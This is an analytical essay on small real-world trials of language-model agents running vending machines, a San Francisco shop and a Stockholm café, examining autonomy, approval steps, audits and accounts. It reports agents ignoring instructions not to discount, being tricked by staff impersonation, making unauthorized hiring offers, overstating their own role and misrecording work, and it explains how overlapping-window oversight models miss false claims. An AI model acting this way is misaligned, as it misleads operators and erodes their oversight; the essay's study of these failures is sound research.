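# Small real-world deployments of language-model agents as evidence about autonomy

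## What these deployments are and why researchers run them

Since 2025, a few companies have had language models run small businesses and, in some trials, control robots, to see how the models behave outside a chat window. The businesses include vending machines in offices, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The money, customers and goods are real, and the shop and the café also have human employees. Most of the published evidence comes from trials run, separately or together, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents.

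The earliest of these businesses was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the set-up in enough detail to reconstruct an ordinary day. An employee asks on Slack for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. The model running the shop, a version of Claude that the staff nicknamed Claudius, searches the web for suppliers and emails a wholesaler. It sets a price in the checkout system and saves the cash balance in a notes file. When drinks run low, it emails Andon Labs, which sends someone to restock the fridge for an hourly fee. Meanwhile, a second employee asks for a discount and a third reports that an order is late.

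Claudius is an *agent*, a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, search or a payment system. Its written instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The *scaffold* is everything built around the model to make it an agent (instructions, tools, notes, reminders, checks). The notes matter because a month of messages and transactions does not fit in the *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The agent therefore loses any fact that it neither wrote down nor looks up again.

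A *field deployment* is a trial in which the agent acts on real customers, money, goods, staff or physical surroundings. In a *simulation*, software or other models play the customers, suppliers and market. Andon Labs had already published a simulation, Vending-Bench, and Anthropic presents the office shop as the logical next step. A field deployment can still include staged parts. In the first phase of the office shop, the customers and the fridge were real, but Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this apparent to the agent. The shop and the café, by contrast, deal with outside suppliers.

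### What autonomy consists of

*Autonomy* is how much an agent decides and carries out without a person starting, approving or correcting the action. It has at least four components, and an agent can have a lot of one and little of another, which a phrase like "AI-run store" obscures.

The deployments differ most visibly in the range of actions they permit. Claudius chose what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. Luna, the agent at the San Francisco shop, Andon Market, was allowed to do more. It received a corporate credit card, internet access and a mission to open a physical store, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It later hired people. An agent that makes many kinds of decisions may still need to pass an *approval step*, where a person must agree before the agent's action takes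 effect. In the second phase of the office shop, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers, the agent could compare suppliers in a web browser but had no payment interface, so it always had to check with a human before buying.

Researchers also run these deployments to see how long an agent can work without help. Anthropic gives this as a central reason for the project, since the economic usefulness of models depends on whether they can work for days or weeks without human intervention. The length of a deployment is a poor measure of this, because a shop that has been open for six months may never have run for six hours without help. Neither of Anthropic's accounts of the office shop gives the typical time between interventions, which would be a better measure.

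Reversibility is easier to overlook. An agent can change a price back in seconds, but a special order that has already shipped is harder to undo. *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*, from the coffee trade site Qahwa World, reports that Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, signed a three-year electricity contract. Mona also hired baristas, and a job offer creates obligations that deleting a database record would not remove. Counting an agent's decisions would give the price change and the contract equal weight, which seems plainly wrong as a measure of how much control the operators have handed over.

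The last ingredient is how often people step in, which published accounts most often leave vague. An *intervention* is any act by the operators that corrects, rescues or redirects the agent during a trial. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), on seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, mentions regular intervention by Andon Labs' team but gives no count. In describing its second phase, Anthropic at least separates physical work, such as delivering items and stacking shelves, from getting the agents out of awkward situations with customers. Only the second is intervention as defined here, because a person who cancels a bad deal, for example, replaces the agent's judgement.

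Public descriptions of the trials tend to blur these distinctions. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its start-up investor, Y Combinator, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder and the chief executive, prefers to speak of businesses with no human decision-makers. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts that phrase with the people who still do the physical work. Yet in August 2025 Andon Labs still required a human for the final step of every purchase. In September 2026 a reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, left Andon Market with the impression that people had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions.

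Anthropic's robot trials show that a model can program a robot without human help and still need a person's approval to proceed. In the first phase, *Project Fetch* (2025), eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude. People directed the work throughout, so the trial measured how much a model helps its users and tells us little about autonomy. In the second phase, reported in *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was given most of the same tasks alone. Nobody helped with the programming, but a researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, entered the initial prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task.

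### The main cases

Eight trials supply most of the evidence. The details of the vending machines and robot dogs come from Anthropic. For Andon Market, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* gives the financial and lease details, and a New York Times headline carried in Ben's Bites' *Inside Andon Market* gives the model. The café's budget comes from the Associated Press, as cited in Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), and Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) gives the opening date. Qahwa World describes the exact version of Gemini as reported but not confirmed. Butter-Bench, unlike the other trials, is a benchmark of robot delivery tasks in household settings, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*.

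| Case | Operator | Model | Place | Dates and duration | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic's San Francisco office | About a month, spring 2025 | A small cash balance; snacks and special orders for staff |
| Project Vend, phase two | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Anthropic sites in San Francisco, New York and London | Several months of 2025, with no clean break from phase one | Cash and stock at several machines; custom merchandise |
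| Project Fetch, phase one | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, helping one of two teams | A warehouse | August 2025 | Robot dogs moving near people; no business |
| Butter-Bench | Andon Labs | Several, for comparison | Household setting | 2025; separate test runs | Robot deliveries; no business |
| Wall Street Journal machine | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude, in the set-ups of both Vend phases | The newspaper's newsroom | Late 2025; Anthropic gives no length | Cash and stock, with reporters trying to break the system |
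| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Union Street, San Francisco | From April 2026; still open in September 2026 | $100,000, a three-year lease, employees |
| Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Google Gemini, reportedly 3.1 Pro | Vasastan district | From 18 April 2026; no fixed end | About $21,000, a lease, employees |
| Project Fetch, phase two | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic gives no site | Three trials, reported June 2026 | A robot dog; no business |

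The sums grow from the fridge to the shop, but I would not read the cases as one experiment at increasing scale.

The deployments differ in the money involved, but also in the model, the scaffold, the task and the people the agent deals with. Project Vend's customers worked for the company that makes the model, while the shop and the café serve the public, employ staff and answer to city authorities.

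### Who runs the trials

Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded Andon Labs in 2023 under the name Vectorview, and Axel Backlund joined later as a co-founder. The company has about ten people. Its stated purpose is to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm, by putting agents to work and recording what they can do and how they misbehave. Petersson's own motive, described in *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, is the belief that artificial general intelligence is likely enough within five years to act as if it will happen. Petersson concedes that wanting to be someone who believes this may be part of the reason for believing it.

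The same outlook led Andon Labs from the fridge to the shop. By 2026 the company considered vending machines too easy for the best models, according to the launch post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. The café then added European bureaucracy to the test. The company also wants to raise an ethical question. Hanna Petersson, of its technical staff, told the news agency AFP that the team wanted to see what problems arise when an AI employs human beings before that becomes common, as The Express Tribune (2026) reports. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Lukas Petersson complains that the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour contains nothing about AIs as employers.

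Andon Labs also has commercial interests. Its main customers are AI labs that want to know how well their models work autonomously, so it makes its money from the firms whose products it tests. In September 2026 it opened a waitlist for Pion, an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously", built on the platform behind its own businesses. The founders deny that they want a chain of AI-run shops; in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) they argue that this future is coming regardless. But Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market beyond marketing for the start-up.

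Barmann is probably right that the shop works as marketing, but it can still produce information. The commercial interest has more effect on which facts reach the public. That interest could favor reports of either success or failure, because Pion needs agents that succeed, while a testing business benefits from agents that fail in interesting ways. Figures that embarrass the operator are therefore better evidence than its general conclusions, as is testimony from employees and visitors who have nothing to sell.

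At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team is responsible for these trials. *Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, but the team has broader reasons for studying shops and robots. Anthropic wants data on what models can do in the economy. It also connects Project Vend to its monitoring of AI autonomy, because a system that could both improve itself and earn money without human intervention would be a new kind of economic actor. Anthropic notes too that malicious people could use a money-making agent to finance themselves. It studies robots because they are one way models could affect the physical world. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by asking whether a model can perceive a scene, understand a robot's state and act reliably on both.

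Anthropic has a simpler commercial interest, because it sells the model being tested and reports that each new version does better than the last are good for sales. In Project Vend it also supplied the premises and nearly all the customers.

### What a chat test leaves out

In a typical chat test, researchers ask a question, grade the answer and discard the conversation, so the model never has to remember on Thursday what it promised on Monday. An agent running a shop does have to remember its promises, and its context window cannot hold the whole history. The trial therefore tests the quality of the agent's notes and whether it consults them as much as it tests the model's intelligence.

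The consequences of an agent's decisions also take time to appear. A generous discount pleases the customer immediately, but the loss shows up only when someone compares the sales revenue with the supplier's bill. Rent and wages are due even after a bad week. A grader who saw only the conversation about the discount might well rate it as excellent service.

Real deployments produce some events that no test designer would think to write. Andon Labs describes a period when customers were asking for refunds that only its staff could issue, and the staff failed to respond. *On Running a Real Business*, the Andon Market agent's account of its own work, describes difficulties including vendors who stop replying, broken tools and cost data that conflict with the prices the shop wants to charge. This account is weak evidence of how well the agent copes, but the problems are recognisably those of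 a shop. Anthropic gives this variety as part of its reason for moving beyond simulation, which it considers limited.

Finally, real counterparties have their own aims. A supplier wants a sale, a permit office wants the correct form, and an engineer wants to see whether the agent will give away stock. At every vending machine site, Andon Labs typically sees several attempts a day to trick the agent. These attempts give the company free testing but make the setting somewhat less realistic, since few ordinary shops have customers like these. Andon Labs accepts this for now, and may move to less hostile settings if models improve and can detect how unusual their situation is.

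## Deciding what the agent may do without a person

An operator sets an agent's permissions through its instructions and its tools, and limits set through tools are much firmer. Andon Labs found that its vending agents commonly gave discounts even when explicitly instructed not to. By contrast, an agent with no means of payment cannot buy anything unless a person pays for it. Anthropic's first office shop used both kinds of limit, and it was simple enough to examine one part at a time.

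### The parts of the first shop

Anthropic published an eight-line excerpt of the instructions it gave Claudius. In the excerpt, Anthropic made Claudius the "owner" of the machine, gave it a name, an email address and the locations of the fridge and the storeroom, and asked it to be concise. Anthropic also told Claudius not to order far more than the space could hold, which was about ten products per slot in the machine and about thirty of each product in the storeroom. The excerpt does not set a maximum discount or list any decisions that only a person could make.

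The starting balance was the closest thing to a spending limit. Anthropic published a placeholder instead of the amount, so outsiders cannot tell how large a mistake the shop could afford.

Claudius searched the web for products and kept notes on the shop's balance and expected cash flow. It talked with customers on Slack, although Anthropic had told it that it was using email, which Anthropic later conceded was somewhat deceptive. Apart from making promises on Slack, the only way it could affect the shop without a person was by changing prices.

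Claudius had to pay Andon Labs for physical work but could ask it questions for free. Making questions free is a sensible way to encourage an agent to ask before it acts, but it also keeps at least some of the cost of human help out of the shop's accounts.

The email tool was among the most tightly controlled permissions on the list, though it looks like the riskiest. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, so its staff could question or ignore any order before anyone spent money. This gave them much the same power as an approval step, although Anthropic does not call it one and does not report whether the staff ever turned an order down.

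### One order, from Slack to the shelf

The request for Dutch chocolate milk shows where people were involved in the process. Anthropic reports that Claudius quickly found two sellers of Dutch products but doesn't describe what happened to the order after that, so the steps after the search come from Anthropic's general description of the shop.

1. Person: an Anthropic employee asks on Slack whether the shop can stock the drink.
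2. Agent: Claudius searches the web and finds the sellers.
3. Agent: it decides to stock the drink and writes to a wholesaler.
4. Person: someone at Andon Labs receives the email, plays the wholesaler and supplies the goods.
5. Agent: Claudius sets a price in the checkout system and asks Andon Labs to restock the fridge.
6. Person: an Andon Labs employee comes to the office and fills the shelf.
7. Person: the customer takes the drink and pays at the iPad.

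Anyone in the office could see the restocking, but the fourth step was hidden even from Claudius and matters more for judging autonomy. The wholesaler was also running the experiment, so it had no reason to haggle hard, stop replying or send the wrong pallet. The first phase therefore gives some evidence about how Claudius chose goods, but very little about how it would have coped with an independent supplier.

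### How the permissions widened

In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius the web browser and also let it set itself reminders, see what each item in stock had cost, and create payment links to collect money from customers before it ordered anything. Claudius still could not pay money out.

Andon Labs kept a similar limit across its seven office machines in August 2025, and its *Safety Report* describes two cases where human checks stopped an agent's error. In one, a customer claimed to have a million dollars to spend, and the agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms. The email failed human review and was not sent. In the other, customers impersonated an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody placed the order because a person still had to complete it. These are only two cases, and Andon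 Labs chose which to publish. Still, both errors would have been embarrassing or expensive, and each check took a person a few moments of reading.

Anthropic also tried having a second agent approve decisions. It gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, another instance of Claude, which announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Approval from a manager like this is no substitute for a person's, though the manager may still be useful for setting targets.

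Withholding a tool also has limits as a safeguard. After a report of theft from the fridge, Claudius asked an employee to act as its security officer and began to negotiate an hourly wage. It had no payroll and no authority to hire anyone, but it could still make an offer by sending a message. Another employee had to point out that the offer was unauthorized. An operator who lists an agent's tools should separately list what the agent can promise, because any agent that talks to people can promise a great deal.

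At Andon Market, Andon Labs removed several of these limits at once. It gave Luna the leased premises to "do whatever it wanted with it", according to the launch post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. Besides the corporate card and internet access, Luna could use a bank account, email and a phone system, according to *On Running a Real Business*, which Luna wrote. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also watched the shop through security cameras.

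AllMind's *AI runs this store*, a summary of an NBC News report, describes the $100,000 budget as a spending cap and adds that people oversaw major decisions. A total cap limits the venture's losses, but it doesn't prevent a single foolish purchase of $20,000. To prevent that, an operator needs a limit per transaction, or a definition of "major" precise enough for software to enforce.

When an agent has a payment card, people tend to check its ordinary purchases after delivery rather than before the order. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a passage from Andon Labs in which Mona, the café's agent, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona proposed cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas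 put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Either nobody had to approve these orders or somebody approved them without thinking about the kitchen. Checking after delivery is tolerable for groceries, since a bad order costs little and the staff notice it the same day, but it is much less suitable for the three-year electricity contract that Mona also signed.

### An audit, decision by decision

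Operators grant permissions one kind of decision at a time, so a record with one row for each decision is more useful than a label such as "autonomous" for the whole business. Each row shows who proposed the decision, who approved it before it took effect, who carried it out, and who could reverse it. The table records four decisions from the office machines and Andon Market this way.

| Decision | Proposed | Approved | Carried out | Could reverse |
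|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase for an office machine, August 2025 | The agent, often after a customer's request | A person, at the final step | The agent prepared the order; a person completed it | Andon Labs, until the final step; after that, only on the seller's terms |
| Price rise on a citrus fruit, Project Vend phase one | The agent | Nobody | The agent, in the checkout system | The agent, at once, for later sales |
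| Lease on the San Francisco shop | Andon Labs' founders | The founders and the landlord | The founders, by signing | The founders, only within the lease or by agreement with the landlord |
| Hire at the San Francisco shop | The agent | Not reported; presumably Andon Labs, as the legal employer | The agent advertised and interviewed; Andon Labs employed | Andon Labs, within employment law |

The purchase is a shared decision: the agent did most of the work, including finding the item and the supplier, but a person gave final approval. The approval step affects what gets bought if that person refuses even one order in fifty. If the person has never refused an order, the agent may be excellent or the approver may have stopped reading, and an operator can't tell which from the audit alone. The operator can find out by adding a few plainly bad orders to the queue.

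The price change is the clearest case of autonomy in the table. Claudius raised the price of the fruit from $2.50 to $2.95 when demand was high, without needing anyone's approval. If the increase had been a mistake, Claudius could have reversed it in seconds. A price that is too low is slightly harder to undo, because customers who have already paid it keep the savings. In the second phase, the change might have needed approval from Seymour Cash, another agent, but still not from a person.

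The lease row has no entry for the agent. In an interview reported by Good Morning America, Backlund said that the two founders signed the lease and then told Luna its instructions. The lease was the largest commitment in the business, and they made it before Luna began work.

The row for the hire is the hardest to fill in. Luna advertised the jobs and held the phone interviews, but Lichtenberg reports that the workers' contracts are with Andon Labs. Someone at the company presumably had to put them on the payroll. An outsider would want to know whether that person could have rejected Luna's choice, or ever considered doing so, and "not reported" is a more honest entry than a guess.

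Such a table is more reliable if its entries come from bank records, contracts and message logs, with the agent's description used only as a lead. It also helps to include a time and a cost in the reversal column, because "could reverse" means little if the operator finds the mistake a week after the goods have shipped.

### Testing the claim of "no human decision-makers"

Taken literally, Petersson's claim is false, because people at Andon Labs chose to open a shop, signed for the premises, set the budget, wrote the instructions and became the legal employer of the staff. Those decisions determined most of what the shop could lose. Andon Market's homepage makes a stronger claim than Petersson's, calling the shop San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique, although Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff.

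Luna made the same sort of claim about itself when it told NBC News that it handled the full business, including "signing the lease", according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. PYMNTS points out that the law required a human notary. Luna was wrong about the very question the audit is meant to answer, which is a good reason not to let an agent fill in its own row.

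The narrower claim that no person makes the routine commercial decisions is more plausible. Luna made this claim most fully in a post written 13 days after the opening. In it, Luna reported making dozens of decisions a day on suppliers, prices, stock, staff schedules and the website, most of them without human input. Luna wrote that no human had first approved that week's decisions to order tinned seafood and greeting cards, sell artists' work on consignment and change the employees' shifts.

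Luna consults what it calls the Board, presumably people at Andon Labs, when a tool breaks, when it lacks a capability, and when it is uncertain about strategy. When a checkout tool failed, for instance, it went to the Board at once. It also turns to the Board or the staff for physical tasks. This division of work is reasonable, but it has a weakness as a safeguard because only the first two triggers are easy to recognise. The third depends on the agent noticing that it is uncertain, so an agent that is confident in a mistake, such as ordering eggs for a kitchen with no stove, will not ask anyone.

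In the post, Luna replied to a reader on the discussion site Hacker News who had asked for logs separating human decisions from the agent's. Luna gave examples instead, then wrote that the real question was whether it "owns the outcomes", and that it does. It cannot own them in the ordinary sense, because if the shop closes, Andon Labs still has a lease to settle and employees to pay.

In September, SFGate's reporter had the impression that people had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions, which seems to contradict the post. Both accounts could be accurate, since they are five months apart and small orders may go through freely while larger ones need a person's approval. Checking the logs would settle the question. Without them, the narrower claim remains plausible but unproven.

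An approval log would also omit some of the most important human work in the shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves, which sounds like the physical labour everyone admits the agent needs. The clerk, Felix, described a larger role in an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted by Slashdot: "It's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. When Luna asks Felix to check something in the back, Felix sometimes ignores the request to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked Felix to remove it.

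In these cases Felix does not carry out the bad instruction, but he never formally approves or rejects it. A less experienced clerk might have started unscrewing the cover, and the shop's record would then be rather different, even with the same model in charge. Felix still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility over time off, so his account does not come from a grudge.

The shop also gives the agent at least one task that the work doesn't require. SFGate's reporter wanted a can of soda but was not allowed to buy it from Felix, who was standing there, and had to pick up a telephone receiver and order it from Luna. Luna at first misheard the brand name as "lollipop". Such sales increase the number of transactions an agent handles, but they are poor evidence that the business needs less human labour.

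Andon Labs' position on approval steps is unclear. The company writes in its Y Combinator profile that "safety from humans in the loop is a mirage", but in its *Safety Report* it promises to keep a person in the loop for high-stakes actions until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand manipulation. The slogan has a sound argument behind it, since people who approve hundreds of harmless requests stop paying attention, and a business that has to wait for them loses much of the benefit of automation. But judging by the company's own evidence of the blocked purchase and the blocked email, the promise is the better policy.

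### Keeping a record and reviewing it

An audit is possible only if someone has kept the evidence, and agents produce a lot of it. In August 2025 Andon Labs could still check nearly every customer conversation by hand. The agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to one another were too much for people to read, so the company had other language models review them.

In the first review, oversight models run alongside the vending agents and report obvious misconduct as it happens. To save money, each model looks at only a short stretch of messages, and the stretches overlap so that related neighbouring messages appear together in at least one. In the second, Andon Labs exports an agent's history from time to time in much longer pieces, also overlapping, and has a reasoning model search them for signs of misbehaviour. The staff also read each agent's notes and its answers to a daily prompt to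 reflect on its goals.

Andon Labs acknowledges that the live reviewers often cannot tell whether an agent is telling the truth. Suppose an agent tells a customer on Thursday that a parcel has shipped. To a reviewer who sees only a window of twenty messages, this looks like good service. To check the claim, the reviewer would need to know whether there was an order on Monday, and overlapping windows do not help when the two events are three days apart.

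The longer review reduces this problem, but it still relies on the agent's inputs and outputs, which may not be enough. Lichtenberg describes an agent that handled errands for about 25 Fortune journalists. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as obtained when they were not, and then bought everything in a rush the night before the event. A reviewer with the complete notes would have seen those items marked as done. Only a comparison with a source outside the agent, such as a seller's confirmation or a card statement, would have shown in time that the agent had not obtained them.

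The record should also include what people told the agent. Andon Labs reports that its employees and some well-meaning customers keep agents on course by reminding them of the profit goal and asking whether a plan is feasible. When an employee does this, it is an intervention, even though it looks like conversation in the log. In one case, an agent had been selling everything for $1, including expensive special orders. Someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, and the agent then wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders. Someone who read only a log of the agent's actions would think it had caught its own mistake, when the credit belongs mainly to the person who asked the question.

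### Opening the platform to other businesses

Until September 2026, nearly all the people supervising these agents worked for Andon Labs or for companies that knew they were hosting an experiment. That month Andon Labs announced Pion for outside users. Pion gives persistent agents access to email, phone, banking, a browser and secure computing environments, according to the announcement quoted by Slashdot. Andon Labs calls it a research preview and admits users from a waitlist.

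Darth Sahara (2026), in *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that the user sets the strategy and a coordinating system called Andonos divides the tasks among other models. In the terms of the audit, the default is that a person proposes the business and agents do nearly everything after that. Each new user has to decide who approves a payment and who would sign a lease or employ a worker.

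Andon Labs says it opened the platform for research. It wants experiments in many more kinds of business than it could run itself, to learn what models can do and where they fail. According to a Japanese summary of the announcement, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), the company also admits that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first. The article sees risky optimism in the company's expectation that smarter models will improve matters.

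The concern about monitoring is well founded. With seven vending machines, the staff could look at almost every customer conversation, and they knew the machines well enough to recognise a strange order. Neither condition will hold for hundreds of businesses in trades that Andon Labs has never worked in. The automated reviewers would have to catch most errors alone, including errors of the kind the company found they miss when they see too little of the record. The waitlist at least lets Andon Labs control how fast the number of businesses grows, and the company could reasonably require new users to keep a person involved in payments and contracts until it has shown that the monitoring works on businesses its own staff do not watch.

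## Judging whether the business worked, and which changes helped

By August 2025, Andon Labs' seven office vending machines had taken in more than $14,000, but none of the agents running them had made a meaningful profit (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Sales averaged about $2,000 a machine, or roughly $28 for each of the 500 or so people who used the machines, but these figures don't show whether any single machine was worth running.

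### What a fair account includes

The basic sum is short:

profit = sales − goods − wages − rent − model use − operators' time

The cost of goods should include delivery fees and anything that spoils. The cost of model use is what the AI company charges for each *token*, a chunk of text about the length of a short word, that the model reads or writes. Operators' time is the easiest cost to leave out, because operators already have salaries and nobody bills the shop for their work.

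An operator could truthfully report either a profit or a loss for the same week, depending on which costs it subtracts. Suppose an office shop sells $400 of goods that cost it $280. It has made $120, or $70 after paying $50 for model use. Subtracting three hours of restocking at $25 an hour turns that into a loss of $5, and also subtracting two hours of an engineer's time at $75 an hour makes it a loss of $155.

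Apart from time spent on research reports, the costs should include staff work that any other business using the agent would have to pay for, such as repairing its tools, cancelling its bad deals and doing the paperwork it could not manage. In a Business Insider interview quoted by Slashdot, Petersson said that Luna sometimes struggled with permits and other legal matters. Anthropic thanks two employees for keeping the fridges and shelves stocked in their offices, and two others for sales advice, but doesn't say whether the shop paid for any of this.

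Sales figures can also mislead by counting money too early. Money that a customer pays in advance is a debt until the customer collects the goods, so an account that treats it as profit can make a very bad deal look like a very good one. The vending agent that sold everything for $1, in a promotion it called "Happy Hour", also offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The shop had received nothing and owed almost $49,000 in goods, but in its report on the promotion to Andon Labs, the agent described the $1,000 as a "major cash injection". The later cancellations presumably prevented most of the loss.

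Luna made a smaller bookkeeping error at Andon Market. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Listing supplies as merchandise records an expense as an asset.

### The first office shop's losses

Anthropic tracked the net value of Claudius's shop during the first phase, and it fell. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes, which it had started selling after one employee jokingly requested tungsten. Claudius lost money through its pricing, not through the purchase itself, which only exchanged cash for goods. It quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost, and some of those prices were below cost. It also gave discounts and free items to customers who pressed for them.

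Conventional financial accounts leave out profit that a shop could have earned but didn't. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. The sale would have earned $85 before delivery costs. Claudius raised a price in response to demand only once, adding 45 cents to a citrus fruit, and it would have had to sell 189 of those fruits to earn as much from the increase.

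Claudius also sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept selling it after a customer pointed this out. A small discount would hardly have helped. Claudius should have used the space in its small fridge for something employees couldn't get for free.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It also offered a useful standard for later trials: an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect for companies to adopt it, only competitive with a human at a lower cost in some cases. The trial had no human shopkeeper for comparison, but few people would have turned down $100 for a $15 pack of drinks, as Claudius did.

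### The second phase, change by change

The results improved in the second phase. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. The margin is the share of sales revenue left after costs, but Anthropic doesn't list the costs it deducted. Anthropic and Andon Labs also added a second machine in San Francisco and opened others in New York and London, though Anthropic joked that a business that couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items might not be ready to expand abroad. Anthropic's margin chart combines all the locations, so a good month in San Francisco could hide a bad one in London.

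The sums remained small. In one message to Claudius, Seymour Cash, the "CEO" agent, celebrated a day's revenue of $408.75, about twice the target. In the same message, it reported quarterly revenue of $2,649.20 against a goal of $15,000, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The $63.55 error is minor, but it is a good reason to take figures from checkout records and bank statements instead of an agent's messages.

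Several changes could have produced the better margins, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

Anthropic says Claudius became much better at finding goods, setting prices that left a margin and completing sales after it moved from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The better models are an obvious possible explanation, but Anthropic reports no trial of the old model with the new tools, or of the new model with the old ones. Sonnet 4.0 was certainly not enough alone, since Claudius was running on it when it offered the Happy Hour credits and, in the same promotion, agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

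**Customer records.** Claudius received customer relationship management software to track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. This was a reasonable remedy because Anthropic had identified memory as a substantial problem in the first phase. Anthropic's chart of the business's performance marks when the software was introduced, but Anthropic does not separately estimate the software's effect.

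Showing Claudius what it had paid for each item gave it a direct way to avoid selling stock at a loss. This helps less with special orders, since the shop may quote a price before it has bought anything. For those orders, the new payment links reduced the risk that a customer would fail to pay. Anthropic does not publish the share of items sold below cost before and after Claudius could see purchase costs, which would be the natural measure of whether that change worked.

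**Required price and delivery checks.** In the first phase, Claudius tended to quote low prices and optimistic delivery dates. Anthropic then instructed it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and delivery estimates lengthened, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes and describes it as a rediscovery of bureaucracy, since a checklist preserves lessons from earlier mistakes. I find this the most convincing item on the list because it directly corrects the behavior behind the cube losses, and prices rose, as one would expect. Still, higher prices can put customers off, so an operator should look at total profit as well as the margin on each sale.

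Anthropic gave requests for custom T-shirts, hats and other branded goods to a separate agent, Clothius. Its most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's name on it. Many of its products made a decent profit, though hats with the shop's own brand sold very cheaply for reasons Anthropic could not explain. Anthropic thinks the clear division of work helped because Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

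The change in products may explain as much as the division of work. Branded goods face less competition than cola, which staff can take free from the office fridge. If branded goods also have higher margins, selling them raises the combined margin even when Claudius sells snacks no better than before. Clothius also made a profit on some tungsten cubes, which became much easier to do after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and engraved the cubes itself. A full account of that profit would spread the machine's cost over the cubes.

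After Seymour Cash, the "CEO" agent, began setting targets and ruling on Claudius's requests, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that refunds and store credits both meant giving up the revenue entirely. Seymour Cash approved about 89% of requests, or eight for every one it denied.

These percentages do not show whether the shop gave away more or less money under the CEO, because Anthropic doesn't publish the starting numbers or the average values. Suppose that in a month the shop gave 100 discounts of $3, ten free items costing $5 each, five refunds of $15 and five store credits of $10, for a total of $475. The reported changes would reduce that to $410, a saving of $65. If the shop had started with ten refunds instead of five, the same changes would have raised the total from $550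 to $635.

The counts have other weaknesses. If the business was growing, refunds could triple while falling as a share of sales. Some refunds are also justified, such as when an order never arrives. An 89% approval rate doesn't prove that the CEO was careless either, because Claudius might have stopped sending its worst requests once it had to ask. Anthropic doubts this reading and suggests that the business may have become profitable in spite of the CEO. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night, and the tokens they used cost money.

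### Why the cause of the improvement is uncertain

Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up, so a good week in the autumn might be due to a newer model, Claudius being shown purchase costs, a stricter instruction, a popular stress ball or all of these. The fall in discounts also has at least two explanations besides the CEO. Anthropic says that better prompts helped to curb unwise discounts and that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

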